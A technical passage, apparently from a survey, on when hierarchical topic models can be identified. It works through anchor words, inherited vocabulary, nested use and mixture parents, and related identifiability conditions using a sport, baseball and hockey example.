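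If each child has an anchor word of its own and W has full row rank, no other rearrangement, such as mixing the children before subtracting, can succeed where this one fails. With K topics, K − 1 of them children, a separable model has K corners, and the children's anchor words occupy all but one. Let j be the word at the remaining corner. Every other parent word i must then be a weighted average of j and the children's anchor words. To match the parent's probability for i, we have to scale row j of A by A(i, parent)/A(j, parent). The children's anchor words can then add to the children's probabilities, but they cannot reduce them. So i fits only if no child's scaled probability exceeds that child's probability for i, which means that r(j, c) ≤ r(i, c) for every child c, the same condition as before.

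The sport topic is the same here, with baseball at (0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0) and hockey at (0.1, 0.4, 0, 0.5). Baseball's ratios are 0.33 for "game" and 0.75 for "team", and hockey's are 0.17 and 1. "Game" has the smallest ratio in both, so it becomes an anchor word for sport. The residual topics are (0, 0.25, 0.75, 0) for baseball and (0, 0.4, 0, 0.6) for hockey. All three topics still use "team", which is fine because sport needs only one anchor word.

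A parent with one child always passes this test, because some word must have the smallest ratio. Each additional child makes the test harder to pass. If the word with the smallest ratio were drawn independently at random for each child, two children of a parent with 1,000 words would share that word only once in a thousand cases. Real topics are not random in this way. A word like "athletics" may be relatively rare in articles about any particular sport, which would give it a low ratio in every child. But the parent passes only if the same word has the smallest ratio in every child, not just most.

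### Two children that leave the parent without an anchor

Now let baseball be (0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0) and hockey (0.1, 0.4, 0, 0.5), with sport still (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). Each child inherits both of the parent's words, but baseball favors "game" and hockey favors "team":

| Word | Baseball's probability ÷ sport's | Hockey's probability ÷ sport's |
|---|---|---|
| game | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| team | 0.25 | 1 |

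The ratio is smallest for "team" in baseball and for "game" in hockey. Subtracting as much as possible leaves residual topics of (0.33, 0, 0.67, 0) for baseball and (0, 0.4, 0, 0.6) for hockey, so "game" remains in baseball and "team" remains in hockey. Sport has no anchor word before or after the subtraction.

No other choice of three topics gives it one, because all four words are corners. Suppose the topics have equal average shares. The probabilities that each word came from sport, baseball and hockey are then:

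- game: (0.55, 0.36, 0.09)
- team: (0.44, 0.11, 0.44)
- inning: (0, 1, 0)
- puck: (0, 0, 1)

"Inning" is a corner because it is the only word that always comes from baseball, and "puck" is a corner for the same reason with hockey. "Game" is a corner because it is the word most likely to come from sport, and any average of the other words would have a lower sport probability. "Team" is a corner too. An average of the other words could match its sport probability of 0.44 only by giving "game" a weight of 0.81, which would make the baseball probability at least 0.30, while that of "team" is only 0.11. Different average shares would change these numbers but not the conclusion.

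A separable model with three topics has three corners, so it cannot produce these frequencies. A four-topic model could, but only by making each word a topic by itself.

Suppose we ask FastAnchorWords, the search of Arora and colleagues, for three words anyway, and a third of the documents are wholly about each topic. The search takes "inning" and "puck" first, in either order. "Game" is then 0.28 from the plane through their rows and the origin, and "team" is 0.23 from it, so the search takes "game". The recovery step must now describe "team" as an average of the three chosen rows, which is impossible. The closest it can get, by squared distance, is 0.6 of "game" and 0.4 of "puck". The resulting topics are:

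| Word | Topic of "game" | Topic of "inning" | Topic of "puck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| game | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| team | 0.33 | 0 | 0.42 |
| inning | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| puck | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

None of these is an original topic or one of the residuals. "Game" is missing from the baseball topic, and the sport topic's distribution is wrong. These errors come from the exact Q, so more documents would not reduce them. They also affect how well the model fits. In a document wholly about baseball, "game" has a frequency of 0.4 and "team" has 0.1. An even mixture of the "game" and "inning" topics matches the frequency of "inning" but gives "game" about 0.34 and "team" about 0.16.

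The error in sport is the most striking, because the data do determine that topic. A third of the documents are entirely about sport, and "inning" and "puck" still separate the other two topics, so the theorem of Gillis and Rajkó applies. Every exact factorization into three topics contains (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), but the algorithm returns (0.67, 0.33, 0, 0). The algorithm assumes that each topic has a word that identifies it, and when that assumption fails, it can get even a uniquely determined topic wrong.

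A statistical test for anchor words could in principle detect the failure. The words "team" and "game" together still single out sport, though neither does alone, because residual baseball lacks "team" and residual hockey lacks "game". This is the idea behind *subset-separability* in *Intersecting Faces* (Ge and Zou, 2015).

### The full distribution or the residual

In the running example, either of two distributions could be called the baseball topic. The first, (0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0), describes the words of an article about baseball. The second, (0, 0, 1, 0), describes what baseball adds to sport. Both fit the same documents, so choosing between them means deciding what a child topic should be.

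The full distribution is closer to the ordinary meaning of "topic". An article about baseball is about one thing, and under the full reading it can have a baseball share of 1. Under the residual reading, it is half about sport and half about a topic consisting of the word "inning", and no plausible article would be wholly about that second topic. The full reading also makes it easy to build parents from their children. *Scalable and Robust Construction of Topical Hierarchies* (2014) describes a tree in which each parent's word distribution is a mixture of its children's. Such a mixture summarizes the subject only if the children include the general vocabulary. A mixture of the two residuals would contain "inning" and "puck" but neither "game" nor "team".

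A residual can also keep much of the parent's vocabulary, because the subtraction has to stop as soon as one word reaches zero. If baseball were (0.48, 0.02, 0.5, 0), "team" would have a ratio of only 0.05. We could subtract just 5% of sport, and the residual would still give "game" a probability of 0.47. A single rare word can therefore determine how much general vocabulary stays in the child. In real text, that word's ratio may also be a poor estimate, since it depends on a few occurrences.

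The main argument for the residual is that it accounts for each word once. Hierarchical LDA, the tree model of Blei and colleagues, assigns every word in a document to one level of the document's path. In an abstract about the maximum-flow problem, their fitted model assigned "the" and "of" to the root, "algorithm" to the middle level, and "flow", "graphs" and "vertex" to the lowest. Blei and colleagues explain that general words tend to move upward because every path includes the root. The model therefore fits best when the root topic gives high probability to words that are useful in all the documents, which lets the lower topics specialize. They contrast this with hierarchical clustering, where a parent summarizes the items below it and so shares its most probable words with its children.

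Residuals also make the problem better defined. Gillis proposes subtracting columns of the data matrix from one another before factorizing it, because the extra zeros leave fewer possible solutions. In some applications, the overlap really is contamination. Katz-Samuels and colleagues mention particle physics, where each sample from a collider mixes several types of particle and the aim is to learn about each type separately, so the description of one type shouldn't include part of another.

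Researchers who evaluate topic hierarchies have tried to satisfy both intuitions. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Affinity, Rationality, and Diversity of Hierarchical Topic Modeling*, criticize earlier models for producing children unrelated to their parents, such as a topic about game music under one about the army. They also criticize children that merely repeat their parents, such as several topics about image segmentation at different levels of one tree. Their model fits the documents at each level separately and discourages overlap between the topics of neighboring levels.

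The two goals can conflict when word probabilities are the only evidence. *HyHTM* (2023) uses a common measure of specialization, the cosine distance between a topic's word distribution and that of the whole collection. In the three-part collection above, this distance is 0.26 for the full baseball topic and 0.76 for the residual. But the full topic's cosine similarity to sport is 0.58, while the residual's is zero because it shares no words with sport. *HyHTM* reports a similar pattern for hierarchical LDA, whose topics became more specialized at lower levels but seemed poorly related to their parents. However, hierarchical LDA draws its topics independently, so subtraction may not be the cause there.

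Comparing the meanings of words, instead of checking whether they are identical, eases the conflict. Word embeddings make this possible by representing words as vectors, with related words such as "inning" and "game" close together. *Label Semantic Expansion via Label Guided Neural Topic Modeling* (2026) uses a score that rises when parents and children have related top words and falls when they have the same ones. By this standard, a residual topic can be a good child. The paper's model had the highest score on two collections with known hierarchies, but it did not always rank highest on a separate measure of how much the words of parent and child differ.

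These scores can rank the two versions of baseball, but they cannot show which one generated the documents. An analyst needs an assumption about W to determine that. If some articles are wholly about baseball, their expected word frequencies are the full distribution, and a method based on pure documents instead of anchor words could recover it.

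## When a parent shows only in how topics occur together

Inherited vocabulary leaves a parent without an anchor word. The other two kinds of nesting cause different problems. Under nested use, the parent can have an anchor word, but the parent's share may vary so little between documents that no algorithm can find the word. A mixture parent repeats words that its children already account for, so any evidence for it must come from how its children occur together. Both problems depend on R, the matrix of average products of topic shares.

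### Two conditions on the topic shares

Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions and a Provably Efficient Algorithm*, work out which topic shares allow an algorithm to recover a separable A. They first divide each entry of R by the average shares of its two topics:

R̄(k,l) = R(k,l) / (aₖaₗ),

where aₖ is the average share of topic k. An entry above 1 means that the two topics occur together more than they would if their shares were unrelated. The two conditions concern the rows of R̄:

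- **Simplicial condition.** Every row is at least some distance γ > 0 from the convex hull of the other rows, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights.
- **Affine independence.** Suppose that some weights, positive or negative, sum to zero and make the weighted sum of the rows zero. Then every weight is zero.

For a separable A, the simplicial condition is necessary and sufficient for finding the anchor words of every topic as the number of documents grows. The stronger condition of affine independence is necessary and sufficient for estimating A itself. Ding, Ishwar and colleagues had already proved that the simplicial condition is necessary in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Novel Word Detection in Separable Topic Models* (2013). These limits apply to any algorithm, because when a condition fails, two different separable matrices can produce the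 same documents.

The proofs use scaled shares: a topic's share of a document divided by its average share across documents. Each entry of R̄ is the average product of two scaled shares. Suppose one topic's row of R̄ is a weighted average of the other rows. Then the squared difference between that topic's scaled share and the same weighted average of the other topics' scaled shares averages zero. Because a squared difference is never negative, it must be zero in every document, so the topic's scaled share equals that weighted average in every document.

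Ding and colleagues illustrate the problem with three topics, where the third topic's share is always the average of the other two. Since shares sum to one, the third topic must take up exactly a third of every document. Suppose that topic is sport, with slightly different words from the running example:

| Word | Sport | Baseball | Hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| game | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| athlete | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
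| fan | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| inning | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| puck | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every topic has an anchor word, and sport's is "athlete". In every document, the expected frequency of "athlete" is 0.4 × 1/3, or 0.13, and that of "fan" is 0.2 × 2/3, also 0.13. We can therefore swap the two words' rows, making "fan" the anchor word for sport and assigning "athlete" to the child topics, without changing any expected frequency. Both the original and swapped matrices are separable, and we could not tell which is right from any amount of text.

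Affine independence can fail even when every anchor word can be found. Suppose every article is half about baseball or hockey and half about banking or farming, with all four combinations equally common. The rows of R̄ are then:

- baseball: (2, 0, 1, 1)
- hockey: (0, 2, 1, 1)
- banking: (1, 1, 2, 0)
- farming: (1, 1, 0, 2)

Apart from a factor of two, this example is from Ding and colleagues. No row is a weighted average of the others, so the anchor words can be identified. But the first two rows have the same sum as the last two, so a word that baseball and hockey use equally, like "season", has the same frequency in every article, as does a word that banking and farming use equally. We therefore can't identify which topics use "season".

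For actual topic shares, affine independence is equivalent to full rank, which Arora and colleagues assumed for their practical algorithm. Ding and colleagues describe affine independence as the weaker condition. But if a weighted sum of the rows of R̄ is zero, the same weighted sum of scaled shares is zero in every document. Each scaled share averages 1 across documents, so the weights must sum to zero, and affine independence fails too. Ding and colleagues' example of a matrix that is affinely independent but not full rank cannot arise from shares that sum to one.

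### A root topic that every document uses

Nested use makes the simplicial condition easy to violate. Consider a two-level tree where each document gives a share θ to the root topic and the rest to one child. Let θ have mean μ and variance v, and let each document choose child c with probability p(c), independently of θ. The entries of R̄ are:

| Pair of topics | Entry of R̄ |
|---|---|
| Root and root | 1 + v/μ² |
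| Root and any child | 1 − v/(μ(1 − μ)) |
| Child c and itself | (1 + v/(1 − μ)²) / p(c) |
| Two different children | 0 |

If v is zero, the root's row is all ones. The row for child c has 1 in the root's column, 1/p(c) in its own column and 0 elsewhere. Averaging the children's rows with weights p(c) gives the root's row, so the simplicial condition fails and we cannot identify the root's anchor word.

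The anchor word has the same expected frequency in every document, so its presence doesn't help predict which other words will appear. A word equally common in all the child topics would behave the same way. The fixed torso in Donoho and Stodden's stick figures has the same problem.

A small amount of variation is enough to satisfy the condition, but only just. For μ = 0.5, two equally likely children and v = 0.01, the rows are:

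- root: (1.04, 0.96, 0.96)
- first child: (0.96, 2.08, 0)
- second child: (0.96, 0, 2.08)

The closest point to the root's row in the hull of the children's rows is their average, (0.96, 1.04, 1.04), at a distance of 0.08 × √3, or 0.14. Each child's row is 1.48 from the hull of the other two rows. In general, the root's row differs from the children's average by v/(μ²(1 − μ)) in the root's column and by −v/(μ(1 − μ)²) in each child's column, so halving v halves the distance.

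### What a steady root costs in documents

Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of documents. To locate the root as precisely, relative to its distance from the others, as a child, we need more documents by a factor of about the square of the ratio of the two distances. With μ = 0.5 and two equally likely children, the factors are:

| Root's share | v | Root's distance | Child's distance | Factor |
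|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | No number is enough |
| Standard deviation 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.03 | 1.43 | 1,700 |
| Standard deviation 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.48 | 114 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 1.15 | 2.21 | 3.7 |

This calculation is rough, because the errors also depend on how common the anchor words are. A formal guarantee depends even more strongly on v. The algorithm of Ding and colleagues projects the rows of the normalized word co-occurrence matrix onto random directions and counts how often each word's row lands farthest along. Only rows at the corners can land farthest, so the algorithm takes the words with the highest counts as anchor words, after discarding near-duplicates from the same topic. If each topic in the v = 0.01 example consisted of a single word, the root's word would land farthest in about 3% of directions and each child's word in about 48.5%.

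The number of documents that their theorem requires is proportional to 1/ρ². The quantity ρ is the smaller of two terms, one proportional to γ² and the other to γ times the smallest winning fraction. When the root's share is nearly constant, γ and the root's winning fraction are both proportional to v. Halving v therefore multiplies the required number of documents by about 16 and the number of random directions by about 4. (The bound of Arora and colleagues, which uses a related constant, grows by a factor of about four.)

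Some modelers deliberately keep the root's share nearly constant across documents. In their analysis of scientific abstracts, Blei and colleagues used settings for hierarchical LDA that give the root an average share of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05 (second row of the table). They explain that holding documents close to fixed proportions of general and specific words makes the trees more interpretable. Hierarchical LDA can use its prior and its one-path rule, rather than anchor words, to decide where a common word belongs. An anchor-word algorithm has neither, so in documents like these the root would be much harder to locate than the children.

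The tree itself can provide evidence about the root. Chakraborty, Lei and Nguyen (2024), in *Learning Topic Hierarchies by Tree-Directed Latent Variable Models*, study a tree model with the same one-path rule, where a document's shares of the topics on its path follow a Dirichlet distribution. They prove that the topic hierarchy is identifiable under certain regularity conditions if the documents are long enough to reveal their own word frequencies. They knew of no earlier work on whether this kind of hierarchy is identifiable.

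Their argument is geometric. In the running example, the expected word frequencies of baseball documents lie on a line from the sport topic, (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), to the baseball topic, (0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0). Hockey documents lie on another line, and the two lines meet at the sport topic, which can therefore be identified even though it has no anchor word. The child topics can be identified too, because a Dirichlet distribution places some documents arbitrarily close to each end of the line. If the baseball topic were the residual, (0, 0, 1, 0), the documents would extend twice as far from sport.

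This method also needs the root's share to vary. If every document were exactly half sport, all the baseball documents would have the same expected frequencies, and there would be no line to extend. The one-path assumption matters too, because an article that used both baseball and hockey would lie on neither line. Chakraborty and colleagues also show that the sets of topics on the different paths determine the exact tree if every topic above the bottom level has at least two children. A parent with only one child can appear on exactly the same paths as that child, and then their use doesn't show which is the parent.

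### A parent that averages its children

Now suppose the parent is (0.3, 0.2, 0.25, 0.25), the even average of the baseball and hockey topics in the running example. Its column does not increase the rank of A. A document that is 0.4 parent and 0.6 baseball has the same expected frequencies, (0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1), as one that is 0.8 baseball and 0.2 hockey, because the parent's share splits evenly between the children.

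The same conversion works for any document that uses the parent, so two topics reproduce all of P. It also works in reverse, so the parent's share in the document above could be anything from 0 to 0.4, where hockey's own share reaches zero. P is the same whichever value we choose.

With K set to 2, an anchor-word algorithm finds "inning" and "puck" and returns the two children correctly. With K set to 3, there is no third corner to find, because every word's row lies on the line between the rows for "inning" and "puck". With exact data, all the remaining distances are zero. In real data, the third word would be whichever one sampling error had moved farthest from that line.

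A mixture parent can still affect how its children occur together. Suppose that sport is a mixture of baseball, hockey and soccer with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If a document has a sport share of h, its total share of baseball is 0.2h plus whatever baseball it uses on its own account. The other two totals are 0.3h and 0.5h plus their own amounts. If those own amounts vary independently of one another and of h, then h is the only reason the totals are correlated. Each covariance is the product of two weights and the variance of h:

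- baseball and hockey: 0.2 × 0.3 × Var(h)
- baseball and soccer: 0.2 × 0.5 × Var(h)
- hockey and soccer: 0.3 × 0.5 × Var(h)

Dividing the second covariance by the third gives 2/3, the ratio of baseball's weight to hockey's. The other ratios follow in the same way, and since the weights sum to one, the covariances determine all the weights. Averaging the children's word distributions with these weights gives the parent's. An analyst could therefore recover the children from their anchor words, calculate R, and use it to infer the parent.

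With two children, the single covariance cannot determine the ratio of their weights. With three, there are as many covariances as unknowns, so a common parent can often be fitted whether or not one exists. Four children make it possible to test for a common parent h. If there is one, the covariance of the first and second children times that of the third and fourth should equal the covariance of the first and third times that of the second and fourth, because both are the product of all four weights and the squared variance of h.

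In a topic model, the topics' own amounts cannot be fully independent, because all the shares in a document sum to one. More baseball leaves less room for hockey, which lowers their covariance and can hide the parent. If baseball and hockey were the only topics, their covariance would be negative whether or not they had a parent. The effect is weaker when many other topics share the rest of the document.

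Several hierarchical models look for parents of this kind. One is pachinko allocation, although *Topic Grouper* (2019) notes that this model has no way to label its higher topics. *Latent Tree Models for Hierarchical Topic Detection* (2016) uses a tree of hidden variables, and those near the top capture co-occurrence between more distantly related words. One of its higher topics is described by "team", "games", "players", "season" and "hockey", and the topics below it include one with "baseball" and "league" and another with "hockey" and "nhl".

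The evidence for such a parent always depends on a model of how the children vary. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) points out that if we make no assumptions about structure or distributions, we can remove a hidden variable with no observed children without changing the likelihood, because direct dependence between its children explains the data equally well. To avoid this, we can restrict the form that the dependence can take.

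### Expansion constraints

Anandkumar, Hsu and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Topic Models and Latent Bayesian Networks Under Expansion Constraints*, do this in two stages. They first replace anchor words with a different condition on A, then apply the same idea to relationships between topics. For the first stage, they require three things:

1. **Non-degeneracy.** A has full column rank, and no topic's share is a weighted sum of the others' shares.
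2. **Expansion.** For every set S of two or more topics, |N(S)| ≥ |S| + d. N(S) is the set of words that at least one topic in S uses, and d is the number of words in the topic that uses the most.
3. **Generic probabilities.** Take any weighted sum of columns of A that gives nonzero weight to a set S of at least two topics. The number of words with nonzero values in the sum is greater than |N(S)| − |S|. In other words, the topics never cancel too many of one another's words.

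The third condition holds with probability one if we add independent continuous noise to the nonzero entries of A. Under all three conditions, the topics are the sparsest vectors that we can make by adding and subtracting columns of A. Q determines which vectors we can make this way, so it also determines the topics, however they are correlated and even if they have no anchor words.

Inherited vocabulary always violates the expansion condition. If S consists of a parent and its child, N(S) contains only the child's words. There are at most d of these, but the condition requires at least d + 2. In the running example, sport and baseball together use three words and would need five. The sparsest vectors in that example are the topic containing only "inning" and the topic containing only "puck", followed by sport. Looking for sparse topics would therefore return the residuals, just as looking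 for anchor words does.

The expansion condition can also fail in hierarchies where topics don't inherit their parents' vocabulary. It requires any two topics together to use at least two more words than the broadest topic in the collection. If a general topic used 5,000 words, two specialized topics of 300 words each would violate the condition even if they shared no words with it or each other.

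A mixture parent fails the non-degeneracy condition because its column is an average of other columns. Nested use can satisfy all three conditions if the topics' words differ enough and the root's share varies. If the root's share is constant, the children's shares add up to a fixed multiple of it, and non-degeneracy also fails.

In the second stage, Anandkumar and colleagues let topics influence one another. Each topic's amount is a weighted sum of its parents' amounts plus noise of its own:

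h(j) = Σₗ λ(j,l) h(l) + η(j).

The parents in this network can have words of their own. If the noise terms are independent and each has nonzero skewness, the joint frequencies of pairs and triples of words determine both A and the influences λ. Pairs alone are enough if the analyst knows an ordering in which parents come before their children.

This model can represent a tendency for baseball to appear with sport, but if some documents contain no sport, it cannot represent a strict rule that baseball appears only with sport. Under that rule, a document without sport has no baseball, so its baseball noise term must be zero. Because the noise is independent of sport, it must then be zero in every document, which makes the amount of baseball a fixed multiple of the amount of sport.

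### Parents identified by the topics they govern

The same approach can recover parents that have no words of their own. Anandkumar and colleagues define a *hierarchical linear model* as levels of variables, with the observed variables at the bottom, where each variable directly influences only the level below. Each pair of neighboring levels must satisfy the expansion and generic-coefficient conditions. The lower level must also be divisible into three groups so that the coefficients for each group have full column rank. It therefore needs at least three times as many variables as the upper level.

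The algorithm first recovers the lowest set of coefficients and the co-occurrence matrix of the hidden variables just above the data. It then removes the part of that matrix due to independent noise, treats those hidden variables as observed, and repeats the process one level up. In a tree where every parent has the same number of children and no two parents share a child, two children per parent are enough for expansion, but the division into three groups requires three. A sport parent could therefore be identified from baseball, hockey and soccer, but not from baseball and hockey alone.

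Estimation errors are larger at higher levels of the topic hierarchy. Anandkumar and colleagues simulated a model with 5 variables at the top, 30 in the middle and 180 observed variables at the bottom. In one setting with 400,000 samples, the relative squared error was 0.09 for the coefficients between the bottom two levels and 0.48 for those between the top two. With 25,000 samples, the errors were 0.27 and 0.93.

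*Deep Discrete Encoders* (Lee and Gu, 2025) uses hidden variables that are either on or off. Each variable's probability of being on is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the variables in the layer above. The observed data can be word counts, which depend on the lowest hidden layer in a similar way. A variable with only one parent is a *pure child* of that parent. An anchor word is like a pure child of its topic, and a topic can be a pure child of a more general topic. When Lee and Gu fitted their model to the 20 Newsgroups collection of online posts, a higher topic that they label "tech" had two pure children, "graphics" and "space".

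Given the number of variables in each layer, their first theorem says that the model is identifiable under two conditions:

- **Condition A.** Every hidden variable has at least two pure children in the layer below.
- **Condition B.** For any two different on-off patterns α and α′ of a hidden layer, some variable j in the layer below, other than those pure children, satisfies Σₖ β(j,k)(αₖ − α′ₖ) ≠ 0, where β(j,k) is the influence of hidden variable k on j. This variable can therefore distinguish the two patterns.

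A third pure child for every hidden variable guarantees condition B. Related results have similar requirements. Lee and Gu report that the strict version of the theorem for *Bayesian Pyramids* (2021), an earlier layered model, requires three pure children per hidden variable. *Learning Discrete Latent Variable Structures with Tensor Rank Conditions* (2024) requires three as well, plus one more neighboring variable. It also assumes that all hidden variables have the same number of possible values and that the observed variables have more. Its method uses an observed pure child as a stand-in for its parent, then looks for clusters among the stand-ins. *Differentiable Causal Discovery For Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (2024) also finds pure children among the measured variables and repeats the process at higher levels.

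A parent with only one child fails condition A. So does a parent in the same layer as children that inherit its vocabulary, since each of its words has at least two parents. Lee and Gu have a second theorem, however, that doesn't need pure children. It guarantees identifiability except for a set of coefficient values with measure zero, meaning that randomly chosen values would almost never fall in it. The variables in the lower layer must divide into three groups:

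- In each of the first two groups, it is possible to pair every hidden variable with a different child of its own.
- In the third group, every hidden variable has at least one child.

Inherited vocabulary can satisfy this condition. Suppose sport, baseball and hockey all use "game", "team" and "coach", while baseball also uses "inning" and "pitcher" and hockey also uses "puck" and "goalie". The first group could pair "game" with sport, "inning" with baseball and "puck" with hockey. The second could pair "team" with sport, "pitcher" with baseball and "goalie" with hockey. "Coach" is enough for the third group because all three topics use it. The original running example has only four words, which is too few because the first two groups alone need six.

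This does not contradict Gillis and Rajkó's theorem that inherited vocabulary prevents a unique factorization. Their alternative factorizations rely on small changes to the parent's document shares, which are impossible in Lee and Gu's model because a topic that is on always has the same effect. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply if documents can be 20% or 70% about baseball, since the model assumes each topic is either on or off.

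The theorem also does not cover strict nested use, where a child is never on when its parent is off. A logistic function never equals zero, so the child always has some chance of being on without its parent. That chance can be very small, for example about 0.7% when the weighted sum is −5.

This small chance matters for identifying the topics. Suppose sport and baseball are both in the lowest hidden layer, and baseball is never on without sport. Every document then has neither topic, sport alone, or both. We could describe the documents with both as sport plus a baseball topic that adds only "inning" and "pitcher", or as a baseball topic that also includes "game", "team" and "coach", used without sport. Both descriptions give the same word counts. A document with baseball on and sport off would distinguish them, because it would contain "game", "team" and "coach" only under the second description.

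## Which weaker conditions survive nesting

Several conditions weaker than the anchor-word condition are also enough to recover topics. Most restrict which topics use which words, and inherited vocabulary violates these for much the same reason that it leaves the parent topic without an anchor word. The others restrict the documents, and nested use violates them.

### Combinations of words

*Subset-separability*, which Ge and Zou introduced, lets a combination of words identify a topic when no single word does. Each of any two topics must give positive probability to some word that has zero probability in the other. Suppose "tax" occurs only in politics and economics, "court" only in politics and law, and "contract" only in economics and law. None of these is an anchor word, but politics is the only topic that uses both "tax" and "court", and the other two pairs identify economics and law.

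We scale each topic's row of W to sum to one and treat it as a corner. Each word's scaled row of P then lies in the region between the corners. An anchor word lies at a corner, while "tax" lies on the edge between politics and economics. Ge and Zou call the region between any set of corners a *facet*, and a facet is *filled* if at least one word lies in its interior. Topics are subset-separable when, for each corner, some group of filled facets has only that corner in common. For example, the edges containing "tax" and "court" meet at the politics corner.

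Their algorithm, Face-Intersect, looks for these meeting points:

1. Take each word in turn and write its row as a weighted average of other words' rows. If the word is inside a facet, only words on the same facet can have positive weight. Adjust the weights until the rows in the average span as many dimensions as possible, which gives the span of the facet.
2. Discard any span that has few words near it or that contains a smaller span from the list.
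3. Intersect the remaining spans to find corners.
4. Find any corners still missing, which must be anchor words, with the greedy search of Arora and colleagues.
5. Use the corners to solve for A.

Each facet needs enough words to span it, with at least one word surrounded by others, so an edge needs at least three words. In simulations with little noise, Face-Intersect found the corners more accurately than the anchor-word algorithm, but the advantage disappeared when the noise reached about 12.5% of the size of the data. Ge and Zou also tested Face-Intersect on simulated mixtures of DNA methylation profiles from five cell types, but not on text.

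Subset-separability fails when a subtopic inherits its parent's vocabulary, because every word that occurs in sport also occurs in baseball. In the running example, "game" and "team" lie inside the triangle of topics, so every filled facet that includes the sport corner also includes the other two.

When several factorizations fit, one way to choose is to take the smallest region that encloses all the words. Ge and Zou prove that this minimum-volume solution is always subset-separable, so it can never consist of a parent and children that inherit its vocabulary. The proof uses the subtraction from the section on inherited vocabulary. Taking a little of the parent out of the child moves the parent's corner toward the child's, which multiplies the volume by 1 − ε. (They write the proof for two topics with the same words, but it works whenever the child uses all of the parent's.)

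In the collection where a third of the documents have shares (0.2, 0.8, 0), a third have (0.2, 0, 0.8) and a third are wholly about sport, treating each third as one document puts the sport corner at (0.14, 0.14, 0.71). The triangle then covers 71% of the available area. Replacing the children with their residuals moves the sport corner to (0.27, 0.27, 0.45) and reduces the coverage to 45%. No smaller triangle can enclose the words, because words now lie at all three corners.

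In the harder example, where baseball favors "game" and hockey favors "team", the residual topics are subset-separable, but Face-Intersect would fail to find the sport topic. A residual child usually lacks only one of the parent's words. Each edge to the sport corner then has only one word in its interior, and the algorithm cannot write that word as an average of others.

Subset-separability restricts only A, so it is compatible with nested use. But the accuracy of Face-Intersect depends on α, the smallest singular value of W after its rows are scaled. α is zero if the root's share is constant, and for small variations it is proportional to the share's standard deviation. If the values Ge and Zou derive for randomly placed words are substituted into their main theorem, the permitted noise is proportional to α⁷. Halving the standard deviation of the root's share would therefore reduce the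 permitted noise by a factor of 128.

### Sufficiently scattered words

*Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos, 2016) uses the *sufficiently scattered condition*, which concerns how far the words spread out. With three topics, and each word's row of A scaled to sum to one, the words are points in a triangle. If every topic has an anchor word, the convex hull of these points is the whole triangle. The sufficiently scattered condition requires only that the hull contain the triangle's inscribed circle.

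With K topics, the circle becomes a sphere containing the points whose coordinates sum to one and have squares that sum to at most 1/(K − 1). A second, more technical requirement is that the hull's boundary touches the sphere only where the sphere touches the sides of the simplex (the triangle's counterpart in higher dimensions).

"Tax", "court" and "contract" would not be enough. If each is equally probable in its two topics, the three words lie at the midpoints of the triangle's sides, and the triangle they form does not contain the circle. Two words for each pair of topics would be enough if one has its probability split 70/30 between the topics and the other 30/70. A two-to-one split is the borderline, because the hull then touches the circle away from the sides. For larger K, every topic needs a word that is more than twice as probable in that topic as it is on average across topics,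 which is a mild requirement.

Huang and colleagues choose the factorization Q = ARAᵀ with the smallest |det R|. Any alternative word-topic matrix has the form AB, where B is invertible and its columns sum to one. The alternative R has determinant det R / (det B)². If A is sufficiently scattered, every column of B has length at most one, so |det B| is at most one and |det R| cannot decrease. It stays the same only if B reorders the topics. The topics may be correlated in any way, as long as R has full rank.

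The condition causes trouble for hierarchies because it requires some words to have coordinates of zero. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) gives the points where the sphere touches the sides. On the side where the baseball coordinate is zero, all the other coordinates of this point equal 1/(K − 1). The hull of the words must contain the point, so the point must be an average of words. Since no coordinate is negative, every word in that average must have a baseball coordinate of zero. The point's sport coordinate is positive, so at least one of these words must occur in sport. The condition therefore requires a word that occurs in sport but not in baseball, just as subset-separability does.

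In the running example, "puck" is the only word missing from baseball, and sport does not use it. Minimizing the determinant would return the residual topics instead of the original ones. The residual topics are separable, so they satisfy the condition and are the unique solution. The determinant of their R is one-sixteenth that of the original topics' R.

The condition also offers little protection against noise. Barbarino and colleagues report that however small the noise is, some sufficiently scattered data have a minimum-volume solution far from the truth. They prove that the solution is robust if the hull contains the part of a larger sphere that lies inside the simplex. The permitted noise falls to zero as this sphere shrinks to the inscribed one. Other things being equal, their general bound would permit about 140 times less noise for the words with 70/30 splits than for anchor words.

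Huang and colleagues tested their algorithm, AnchorFree, on two collections of news articles. They repeatedly chose a few categories at random, fitted one topic per category, and clustered the articles by their estimated topic shares. The table shows the proportion of articles in the correct cluster:

| Collection | Categories | AnchorFree | Four anchor-word methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT2 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.62–0.64 |
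| TDT2 | 25 | 0.74 | 0.37–0.47 |
| Reuters-21578 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Reuters-21578 | 25 | 0.47 | 0.26–0.37 |

In one trial with five TDT2 categories, FastAnchorWords selected "predicts", "slipping", "cleansing", "strangled" and "tenday" as anchor words. Two of its topics were about the White House scandal, and none was about a school shooting in Arkansas. AnchorFree found a separate topic for each category. AnchorFree did worse on some measures. An anchor-word method produced topics with more closely related words on Reuters, and AnchorFree's topics had more leading words in common with one another on TDT2 with 20 or 25 categories. In a longer version of the paper, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2019) also tested LDA, which grouped 61% of the articles correctly in the 25-category TDT2 test.

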